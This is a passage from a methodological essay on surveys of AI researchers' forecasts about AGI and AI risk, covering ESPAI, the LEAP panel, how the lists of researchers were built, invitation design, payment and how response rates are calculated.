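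If company researchers expect faster progress because they have seen more evidence, survey organisers should give their forecasts extra weight. But if people who already expected fast progress are more likely to join the companies, the divide is a selection effect, like the one among AGI specialists, and doesn't justify extra weight. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path, which may mean that inside knowledge doesn't convince everyone, or that doubters are more likely to leave.

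How the interviewers recruited participants could have made the divide between academics and company researchers look smaller or larger than it is. Academics who have published on intelligence explosions have thought about them far more than most academics, so typical academics may be further from the company researchers or have no settled view. But some participants came through contacts from MATS, a training programme for researchers in AI alignment, and company staff in that network may worry more than their colleagues. Seniority also differed, since five of the nine academics were PhD students and all seven company participants were research scientists. Field and colleagues state that their sample was not random and make no claim about a consensus. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but it would be wrong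 to report this as the view of 80% of AI researchers, because the interviews are much better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### Safety researchers as a separate group

A smaller survey suggests that a researcher's subject can matter more than their employer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of 10%. Most of those he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, a Cambridge AI safety fellowship with which he was affiliated. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

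Respondents described themselves as academics (73), industry engineers or researchers (18), safety researchers (10) or something else (9). They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
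| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff were within half a point of each other on all nine statements. Safety researchers differed from academics by a point or more on five of them.

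The groups are small, and fewer people answered than their sizes suggest. Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 1.57, so some of the ten safety researchers must have skipped the question. All nine of their averages are consistent with seven respondents, and all nine industry averages are consistent with 14. Given how widely ratings varied across the survey, chance could easily produce gaps like those between industry and academia. The differences between safety researchers and everyone else are too large for chance to explain as easily, but they are based on a few people, most of whom came from one fellowship.

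The mix of groups can even decide which way a result points. Across the whole sample, the average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. If the three groups in the table had counted equally, it would have been

(1.57 + 3.27 + 3.57) ÷ 3 = 2.80

which is slightly on the side of disagreement. Neither number is the opinion of AI researchers unless the groups have the same shares as in the field.

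Field also compares the groups' "AGI timelines", which are preferences about when AGI should be built. In industry, 36% wanted development to go as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, and most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". These answers can't be compared with ESPAI's forecast dates, because somebody who wants AGI never to be built may still expect it within five years.

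Field's industry group, like ESPAI's, was not limited to the leading companies, so neither survey contradicts the interviews. The divide may be between a few frontier companies and everyone else, but no survey of published authors has yet had a large enough separate sample of those companies' staff to test this.

### Panels whose members the organisers select

Organisers who want particular kinds of experts can approach them directly and survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and sends a new survey about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the institute wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It looked for them in four communities.

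| Community | Main ways of finding people | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, an existing panel of economists, conference attendees | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
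| Policy | Research staff of institutions prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The institute recruited fewer people from industry than from computer science, although it had listed more than twice as many and offers experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys. It also invited 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. After members joined, the institute sorted them again by current employer, because a highly cited academic may since have moved to a company. Under this second sorting, the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys consisted of 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

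In a panel like this, the organisers define the population by their own judgement. Murphy and colleagues treat their initial list as the target population. They can check how well the respondents match that list, but there is no independent count of "experts whom policymakers would consult" to check the list against. The panel's median also doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers, because the institute gives each of the four communities a quarter of the weight, and two of them are economists and policy experts.

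The check against the list found two large mismatches. Staff of top AI labs, defined as the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power, made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties very broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. They then weighted the answers to bring both groups closer to their shares of the list. After weighting, lab staff made up 16% of the sample, so each of them counted about 2.2 times as much as a member from outside the top labs. People with ties to effective altruism fell to 12%, so each counted about a third as much as someone without such ties.

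Weighting did not substantially change any of the results. This suggests that the mix of members did not distort them much, but weighting can't correct for any differences in opinion between the lab employees who joined and the many who did not. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes a month on forecasts, and employees willing to give that much time may be unusual in other ways.

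In those surveys, differences between the four communities were small and rarely statistically significant. This appears to conflict with the divide that Field and colleagues found, but LEAP's industry group is too mixed to test it, since only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A moderate difference between company staff and academics could also be real and still not reach statistical significance, because experts' answers vary widely. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the middle half of experts ranged from 9% to 30%. With that spread, and assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the medians of two groups of 76 could differ by up to about six percentage points through chance alone.

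LEAP's members differed sharply from the heads of the companies. Murphy and colleagues write that lab leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected. An organiser should not treat a chief executive's forecast as a summary of staff opinion.

The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's summary compares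 experts with the public and with superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate predictions, but includes no separate date for company staff.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes it easy to misread. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and so the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That expert would reach an even chance when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or around 2057. That year is fairer to compare with ESPAI's 2047, although ESPAI's HLMI must also handle physical tasks. The choice of panelists affects both the forecasts and the outcome being forecast, because members predict what a majority of the panel will one day say. Somebody who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2040 if they think their fellow panelists will be slow to recognise it.

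A lasting panel can track how the same people's answers change, which repeated surveys of new people cannot. By the eighth survey, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Since the same people answered both times, a change in who took part cannot explain the increase. The result may still apply less well to others, because people who stay on a panel for nine months may differ from those who leave.

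### Signed statements

Far more company employees have signed a public statement than have joined any of these samples. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

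The statement has 1,171 signatures, but it does not report how many people were asked to sign. The share who signed would be 78% if the organisers had approached 1,500 employees, but less than 8% if they had approached 15,000. Even a count of invitations would leave the opinions of those who did not sign unknown. They may disagree, never have heard of the statement, dislike one sentence in it, or not want their names on a public list that their managers can read. Unlike the statement, a survey can record disagreement in confidence.

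The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which someone could support without wanting to slow down now. They also gave no dates, so the statement can't be used to estimate when company staff expect AGI. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that at least 1,171 employees, some of them very senior, were willing to sign this request. That is enough to refute a claim that only outsiders want this ability, but not to support a claim about most employees. A survey of 100 randomly chosen staff would be better evidence for that, if nearly all of them answered.

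### Describing opinion and forecasting well

Whether to survey company staff, academics or a selected expert panel depends on the purpose of the survey. A survey meant to describe what researchers think needs a defined population and a sample that represents each part of it proportionally. Careless opinions count as much as careful ones in such a sample, because both are part of what the field thinks. A survey meant to forecast when AGI will arrive needs accurate forecasters, who don't have to be representative, so ten people with excellent judgement would be more useful than a perfect sample of thousands.

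The two aims also call for different questions. Murphy and colleagues observe that the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey asked for opinions about AI's effect over the next 20 years without defining measurable outcomes. Nobody can later mark such answers right or wrong, so their value lies in describing the people who gave them, and everything depends on who those people are. LEAP asks about measurable outcomes wherever it can and rewards accuracy with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of

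0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If respondents exaggerate and say 100%, their expected score worsens to 0.30. This gives a company employee with a stake in optimism, or an academic with a reputation for scepticism, a reason to set that interest aside.

Early results favour company leaders, the group with the most obvious stake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026. In ESPAI's December 2024 edition, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing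 mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. The comparison covers a single period of unusually fast progress, so anybody who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well, with or without inside knowledge. Todd had also published his own forecasts and taken part in LEAP, and he chose which predictions to compare. The scores for company leaders also don't cover their staff, whose forecasts nobody has yet collected in large numbers.

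If Todd's ranking holds up, it is a reason to give company insiders more weight in a forecast, but a description of the field should still weight them by their share of the population. LEAP's weighting, which pulls lab employees towards their share of the invitation list, therefore suits a description of the experts on that list but may be wrong for predicting AGI. Organisers can serve both purposes by publishing each group's answers separately, so that readers can weight them either way. Publishing separate results for staff of the leading companies would require a much larger group than the 20 in LEAP's first three surveys.

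## Building the list of researchers to contact

Once organisers have chosen a target population, they need names and addresses. Surveys of AI researchers often take them from published papers, because conferences post every accepted paper with its authors' names, so organisers don't have to ask companies or universities for staff lists.

### From papers to working addresses

Organisers start by choosing venues and a year. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts used papers from 2022 at five conferences and one journal. AI Impacts explains that it chose mostly conferences because they publish most machine-learning research.

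| Venue | Full name | Coverage | ESPAI editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) | Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems | Machine learning | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| ICML | International Conference on Machine Learning | Machine learning | 2016, 2022, 2023 |
| ICLR | International Conference on Learning Representations | Machine learning, especially neural networks | 2023 |
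| AAAI | AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence | AI in general, including planning and reasoning | 2023 |
| IJCAI | International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence | AI in general | 2023 |
| JMLR | Journal of Machine Learning Research | Machine learning | 2023 |

AI Impacts places NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the top tier of machine-learning conferences, with AAAI and IJCAI just below. Reviewers at such venues reject most of the papers they receive, so somebody can work on AI all year without making the list. The more papers a researcher submits, the likelier they are to be on it. Suppose each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, independently of the others. A researcher who submits one paper a year has a 25% chance of being on the list, and one who submits four has a chance of

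1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

With one year of papers, the more prolific researcher is 2.7 times as likely to be on the list. With two years, the occasional author would have a 44% chance of being listed and the prolific one 90%, so the ratio would fall to 2.1. A longer period therefore gives occasional authors a fairer chance, but it also brings in older addresses and more people who have left research. Even with a single year, some papers were about 20 months old when the 2023 invitations went out in October.

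Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names for their 2023 survey. They report that the people who opened the survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues. If that average holds for the whole list, the venues had about 28,000 author entries for 21,800 people. Organisers have to merge such entries so that someone with papers at three conferences doesn't get three invitations. Merging by name can combine two researchers called Wei Zhang, and it can miss that "Kate" on one paper is "Katherine" on another. The paper does not describe how the team handled these cases.

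The team then searched for email addresses in the authors' papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team shuffled the addresses before setting aside two small groups to test whether payment helped, so each group was a random sample of the whole list. Some of the addresses did not work.

| Stage | People | Share of names |
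|---|---|---|
| Names from 2022 papers | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address did not bounce or fail | 18,459 | 85% |

About 3,300 authors, or 15%, therefore had no chance to take part. The true number is probably larger, because old university accounts can accept messages that nobody reads. Recent graduates and people who have changed employers are probably the hardest to reach, so the missing authors are unlikely to be a random sample.

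The unreachable authors would have to hold unusual views to change the headline date much. If they make up 15% of the list and would have given HLMI by 2047 an average chance 10 percentage points lower than everyone else, including them would lower the overall average by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. The published curve rises by about two points a year, so the date would be less than a year later.

### How the ESPAI list grew

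| Edition | Papers from | Venues | Invited | People contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 | NIPS, ICML | All authors | 1,634 |
| 2022 | 2021 | NeurIPS, ICML | Random half of authors | about 4,271 |
| 2023 | 2022 | All six | All authors with a known address | 20,066 |

In 2019, between the first two editions, another team sent a similar survey to 2,652 ICML and NeurIPS authors. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from 296 of them. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), this team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, which makes much of its data not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

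The 2022 edition went to half the authors because the rest were set aside for a different survey. The split was random, so it added no coverage error. AI Impacts found some addresses in its own 2016 records and those of the 2019 team, so authors who had published in earlier years may have been slightly easier to reach than newcomers.

The number of people contacted grew 4.7-fold between 2022 and 2023, and only part of that growth came from the new venues. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If the same was true of everyone contacted, about 11,600 of them would have qualified under the old rule, compared with about 8,500 in the two halves of the 2022 list. The growth then breaks down as

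2 (both halves) × 1.36 (more NeurIPS and ICML authors) × 1.73 (new venues) = 4.7

So inviting everyone instead of a random half enlarged the survey more than the four extra venues did.

### How far the wider list explains the shift from 2060 to 2047

Adding authors from new venues might have caused part of the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 editions. The most direct check would be to compare NeurIPS and ICML authors' answers in 2022 with those in 2023. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison, but they report one within the 2023 survey that serves nearly the same purpose.

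Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the added venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by 0.25 years, although the table does not show which was earlier. The combined date has to fall between the two, so leaving out the second group would have moved the combined date of 2047 by three months at most, about 2% of the 13-year shift.

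ESPAI also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, as opposed to every task, better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The two groups differed by 6.3 years, so the wider list could explain at most 13% of this shift. Among the other 36 milestones compared, the groups differed by more than a year on only two, playing all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

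Grace and colleagues report no margin of error for the three-month figure, and the samples are small enough that two groups with identical views could easily have differed by a year or two. But even a five-year gap would not change the conclusion. Authors from the new venues made up 42% of the total, so if they had expected HLMI five years sooner than the others, adding them would have moved the combined date by about two years. To account for all 13 years, they would have had to expect it roughly 30 years sooner.

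Decisions made after the survey can affect the results more than adding venues appears to have. AI Impacts first reported the date forecast in the 2022 survey as 2059, and Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The comparison by venue cannot rule out that different kinds of NeurIPS and ICML authors answered in the two years. A real change of opinion more likely explains most of the shift, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two editions. The date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, when the venues stayed the same.

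### The 2024 edition

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 and mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond, so the list was presumably at least as long as in 2023. AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (July 2025), and Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" after a journal published the 2023 paper in October 2025.

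No full report appears to have come out by early December 2026, although Todd quotes one of the edition's forecasts about mathematics. The latest fully reported ESPAI results therefore come from people who published in 2022, before the large growth in AI research and investment that followed ChatGPT.

### Who is missing and who counts too much

The most obvious gap in a list built from publication venues is company researchers who do not publish, and adding more venues would not close it. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. These figures describe people who publish, so they don't measure the share of all AI researchers who work for companies.

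Adding venues to the six on the ESPAI list would help reach researchers who publish elsewhere. The six do not include the specialist conferences on language, computer vision or robotics, although some researchers who publish at those conferences also publish at the six. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences. Its target population was 6,323 people, equal to almost a third of the number ESPAI contacted in 2023.

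The overlap between venues gives a rough idea of how many publishing researchers the list misses. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Among people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 1,904 at one of the four added venues, and 529 at both. If publishing at one set of venues were unrelated to publishing at the other, the number of researchers who might have appeared at either would be

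1,895 × 1,904 ÷ 529 ≈ 6,800

Only 3,270 appeared, so the list would cover slightly less than half of such researchers. The assumption is doubtful because prolific authors are more likely to publish at both sets of venues, which makes the estimate too low, while specialists who stay with one kind of venue make it too high. The estimate also excludes researchers who never submit papers to such venues.

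Sampling from author lists may give students too much weight. A doctoral student whose only paper had eight authors counts as much as the professor who runs the laboratory. The median participant in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for just five years. Equal weight is appropriate if the target population is all active researchers, but the list has too many newcomers if the survey is meant to collect the judgement of experienced experts.

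The choice affects some results. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, 48% did, so their median would be slightly below the often-quoted 5%. The share did not fall steadily as citations rose. Compared with 58% overall, it was 62% among people with at least 100 citations, 59% with at least 1,000 and 56% with at least 10,000. The paper does not give the size of these groups, and the most senior ones may be small.

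The geographic makeup of the list also affects the results. The 2016 list covered people from 52 countries. Grace and colleagues break down the 2023 HLMI forecasts of 1,609 people by region of undergraduate study. Of these people, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If organisers added venues that raised the Asian share from 39% to 60%, the combined date would move about 2.3 years earlier (0.21 × 11), even if no one's forecast changed. Only about one in ten of the researchers the team looked up were women.

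### Other ways to build a list

| Source of names | Whom it can reach | Main gaps | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of recent papers | Thousands of publishing researchers | People who publish elsewhere or not at all | Finding addresses |
| Conference attendees approached in person | Attendees, including those without a paper | People who did not travel | Staff and travel for each event |
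| Membership of a professional association | Members, often from many branches of AI | Researchers who never joined | Low if the association helps |
| Citation ranking | The most prominent researchers | Nearly everyone else, especially newcomers | Low for a short list |
| Organisers' own selection | Any group they can identify, including company staff | People whom they overlook | Searching and checking each person |

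Approaching conference attendees avoids most address problems because people write down addresses they currently use. It can also reach company engineers who came to learn or recruit and had no paper to present. But it is slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 406 addresses at conferences in Stockholm and Prague, about 2% of the number AI Impacts found through desk research in 2023. Attendance also depends on travel budgets and visas, and only one of a paper's six authors may go.

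A membership list can take the least work to use, because the association can reach everybody with a single message, as it did for Müller and Bostrom's Greek group. But if the association sends the invitations and keeps the names private, the organisers can't look up the people who did not answer.

Citation rankings are easy to reproduce and check, but citations build up over decades, so a ranking favours older researchers and older topics. Müller and Bostrom's 100 most-cited authors would amount to less than 0.5% of the names that AI Impacts collected in 2023. Such a list suits a survey of eminent researchers, but it covers the whole field much less completely than an author list does.

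Organisers who select people themselves can include company researchers whom lists of paper authors miss, as the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do for its panel. But another team may not be able to reproduce their choices. AI Impacts makes this criticism of the list used for the UCL survey, and says its own practice of writing to every author it can reach is more transparent.

Paying respondents adds to the cost of a survey whichever list the organisers use. AI Impacts mentions sending $50 each to about 2,000 people, or about $100,000 in total. The total depends on how many people respond, so a longer list adds little to it if the extra people do not reply.

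Organisers can also combine lists, for example by adding the credited contributors to large AI models to an author list. They need to record every list on which each person appears. This record helps them avoid inviting the same person twice and lets them test later whether the additional people changed the result, as Grace and colleagues did for the four new venues.

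## Inviting researchers and calculating the response rate

Once organisers have a list of working email addresses, they have to persuade busy researchers to open an email from a stranger and spend 15 minutes on a survey. They want as many responses as possible, but they also want the decision to respond to depend little on the recipient's opinions. These aims can conflict, since a subject line about human extinction might attract many responses, mostly from people who already worry about it.

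### How people decide whether to take part

Leverage-saliency theory describes how the features of an invitation affect this decision. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) developed it for household surveys in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*. The same feature can attract one person and put off another. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a particular person, and in which direction. Its saliency is how prominent it is in the request. A payment matters a great deal to some people, but an offer can't influence anyone who doesn't notice it.

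Suppose Lena, the imaginary language-model researcher, enjoys discussing HLMI, while her colleague Marco finds the subject silly. The topic is worth +4 to Lena and −3 to Marco. For both, a $50 payment is worth +3 and the time needed is worth −2. Each accepts if the values of the features that the invitation makes prominent add up to more than zero.

| What the invitation makes prominent | Lena | Marco |
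|---|---|---|
| Topic and time | 4 − 2 = +2, accepts | −3 − 2 = −5, declines |
| Topic, payment and time | 4 + 3 − 2 = +5, accepts | −3 + 3 − 2 = −2, declines |
| Payment and time | 3 − 2 = +1, accepts | 3 − 2 = +1, accepts |

Nobody adds up points like this, but the example shows why the parts of an invitation have to be chosen together. Adding $50 to an email that advertises the topic makes Lena keener but still doesn't persuade Marco. Offering the $50 but leaving the topic vague persuades both, but then someone who cares about the subject and not about $50 has no reason to accept.

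*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* derives three predictions from the theory. People interested in a topic should agree to a survey about it more often than others, payment should narrow that gap, and the gap should bias results related to that interest. In the example, a payment worth +6 to Marco would persuade him to take part even if the email named the topic. *A low cost method to try to improve panel survey representation* argues that organisers who followed the theory more closely would not have to accept worse recruitment to save money, since rewording an email costs almost nothing.

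### What the invitations left out

Organisers of surveys on the future of AI have mostly sent vague invitations. In 2016, Grace and colleagues did not mention the content or goals of ESPAI in their email. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also contained links to earlier editions and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients could find out more. Evidence about recipients' views is needed to judge how far this wording prevented them from selecting themselves by opinion.

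*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked AI researchers whether machines might one day feel and perceive, but its recruitment emails said only that the survey was related to AI.

The sender's affiliation can also affect whether researchers respond. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations under different combinations of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI Impacts and no organisation. Some researchers associate several of these organisations with concern about AI risk. AI Impacts reports that every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9%, compared with about 17% after several reminders. Response rates varied more with the stated affiliations, but without a sensible pattern. Invitations that named only Oxford did especially well, while those that named both Oxford and the Future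 of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

Grace warns that this was not a careful scientific experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent out tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on versions that looked promising. If a logo appears mainly in emails with a better opening line, nobody can separate the two effects. Response rates also vary more by chance in small batches. With 100 invitations and a true response rate of 8.5%, the observed rate could easily fall between about 3% and 14%. Grace thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logos had notably encouraged people to take part, which is reasonable if the effect was large.

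Even a careful version of the trial would have missed a change in who answered. If the MIRI logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, the average answer would change but the response rate would not. To detect this, organisers would have to assign the logos at random and compare the answers as well as the response rates.

### Payment, reminders and length

Grace and colleagues offered a financial reward in 2016. The 2019 survey of machine-learning authors instead used a lottery that offered a $250 gift card to one in every ten respondents, worth $25 per person on average (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In 2023 ESPAI offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation to charity.

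The 2023 organisers first tested payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, or about 1,000 people in each group. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had a "substantially higher" response rate, but give no figures. The groups were large enough for a convincing test, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. The team invited both groups on 11 October, had started inviting everyone else by 15 October, and then offered $50 to the unpaid group too. The comparison therefore covers only the first few days, when people who respond quickly are overrepresented.

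Without the figures, other organisers can't work out what an extra answer costs. Suppose that 8% of 1,000 people would answer without payment and 15% would answer for $50. The payment adds 70 answers, but the organisers have to pay all 150 people, so each extra answer costs $7,500 ÷ 70, or about $107.

Surveyors could also invite fewer people and pay them more. A budget of $100,000 buys 2,000 answers at $50 or 1,000 at $100. Halving the number of answers widens the usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 from about 2.2 points to 3.1. But if the 1,000 answers came from a random sample of 4,000 researchers, the response rate would be 25%. When most invited people do not answer, that response rate could easily be worth the loss of precision. AI Impacts says it could still pay some people much more than $50 and measure the effect.

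A $50 payment may matter more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so it can weaken selection by interest but add some selection by income. The offer also differed between countries. The payment service could not send rewards to some participants in 2023, and the invitation warned that people in some places could only choose a donation. Dreksler and colleagues, who also paid $50, used a separate service for respondents in China and Israel.

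Advance notice and reminders cost much less. In 2023 most people on the ESPAI list received an announcement on 10 October, an invitation on 15 October and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. The organisers invited questions in the announcement and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. They told recipients that the results would be anonymous and sent each one a private link, so that people outside the list could not easily take part.

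The survey closed on 24 October, nine days after most people received their invitation. The 2016 and 2022 editions each stayed open for more than seven weeks. Four reminders in nine days reach people who forget, but they don't help those who are on leave, ill or rushing to meet a conference deadline. In 2022, the response rate was 8–9% before reminders and about 17% after them, which suggests that reminders bring in roughly as many people as the first email does, although the trial was not designed to measure this.

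Fewer people abandon a short questionnaire. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes. The median completion time was 17.4 minutes in the 2019 survey and 16 minutes in the 2023 ESPAI. Dreksler and colleagues recorded a median of 30 minutes among AI researchers, though this included time when respondents had the survey open but were doing something else.

Comparing the surveys by Grace and Dreksler suggests that length lowers the response rate, though it may not explain the whole difference. Both used the list of people who had published at the six venues in 2022, paid $50 and kept the topic vague. Grace's survey, ESPAI, took 16 minutes and had a response rate of 15%, while Dreksler's took 30 minutes and had a response rate of 6.2%. Among those who started, 95% finished the shorter survey and 86% the longer one. However, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to these people in May 2024, seven months after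 they had received several emails about ESPAI, and some may have been tired of surveys. The addresses were also older, and about 11% of the invitations bounced, compared with 8% for ESPAI.

Researchers will sometimes complete a much longer questionnaire. *Success in Science* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of scientists in Poland that took a median of 40 minutes to complete. Its organisers invited 65,300 people, sent two reminders over about four months and received 11,315 full responses, a response rate of 17%.

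### How to calculate a response rate

A response rate is a fraction, and organisers have some freedom in choosing both numbers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) limits that freedom by sorting everyone on the list into standard categories:

- people who completed the questionnaire
- people who completed enough of it to count as a partial response
- eligible people who did not respond, because they refused, broke off early, never received the invitation or had some other reason
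- people whose eligibility is unknown
- ineligible people, whom the calculation leaves out

The general formula is

**response rate = responses ÷ (responses + eligible non-respondents + e × people of unknown eligibility)**

where e is the share of the unknown group that the organisers assume to be eligible. AAPOR's six formulas differ in whether organisers set e at 1, estimate it or set it at 0, and in whether they count partial responses. An organiser who names the formula lets readers compare the rate with others.

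Eligibility is usually simple in a survey of authors, because anyone with a paper at the chosen venues qualifies. Authors whose email addresses no longer work are therefore still eligible, and removing them from the denominator raises the response rate without adding any responses. The table shows how much this matters for the 2023 ESPAI by dividing each of three possible numerators by the number of names collected (about 21,800), addresses found (20,066) and working addresses (18,459).

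| Who counts as a respondent | Share of all names | Share of addresses found | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey (3,270) | 15.0% | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| Finished (about 2,640) | 12.1% | 13.2% | 14.3% |

The published response rate of 15% fairly describes the people the emails reached. For everyone who published at the six venues, 13% is a better estimate, though even that doesn't account for emails that went to spam. The two rates are close in this survey because few people dropped out and most addresses worked.

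Dropouts matter more in other surveys. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports 4,102 responses to a survey of machine-learning researchers, 2,385 of them finished. Of the other 1,717 people, 153 got beyond the first five questions. Counting everyone who started would multiply the response rate by 1.72. The team analysed only the finished responses, after checking that including the rest would change no result by more than 3%.

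*Success in Science* takes the opposite approach. Its response rate of 20.97% counts all 13,694 people who opened the Polish survey, including 2,153 who stopped before they were halfway through. The first ESPAI reports 352 respondents, but its comparison with non-respondents covers 406 respondents, which would make the response rate 25% instead of 21%.

The 2019 survey shows how far a rate for the whole survey can differ from the rate for its main result. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 524 responses from 2,652 authors, or 20%. Only 296 of those responses entered the analysis of the forecasts. The team excluded 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities fell over time when they should have risen, and two who had typed unintelligible text. For the forecasts, the rate is therefore

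296 ÷ 2,652 = 11%

In the formula for nonresponse bias, this raises the multiplier from 0.80 to 0.89. Calling all 214 people item non-respondents may be slightly unfair, because a technical error had removed some questions from part of the surveys. The team sent out a corrected version in March 2020, but some people may never have seen the missing questions.

Zhang and colleagues give a different rate for the same survey, 17% (524 responses from 3,030 people). Their total includes respondents to the 2016 ESPAI whom they contacted again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports this group separately, with 84 responses from 352 people. If the 524 include those 84, the rate among the newly contacted authors was 440 out of 2,652, also 17%.

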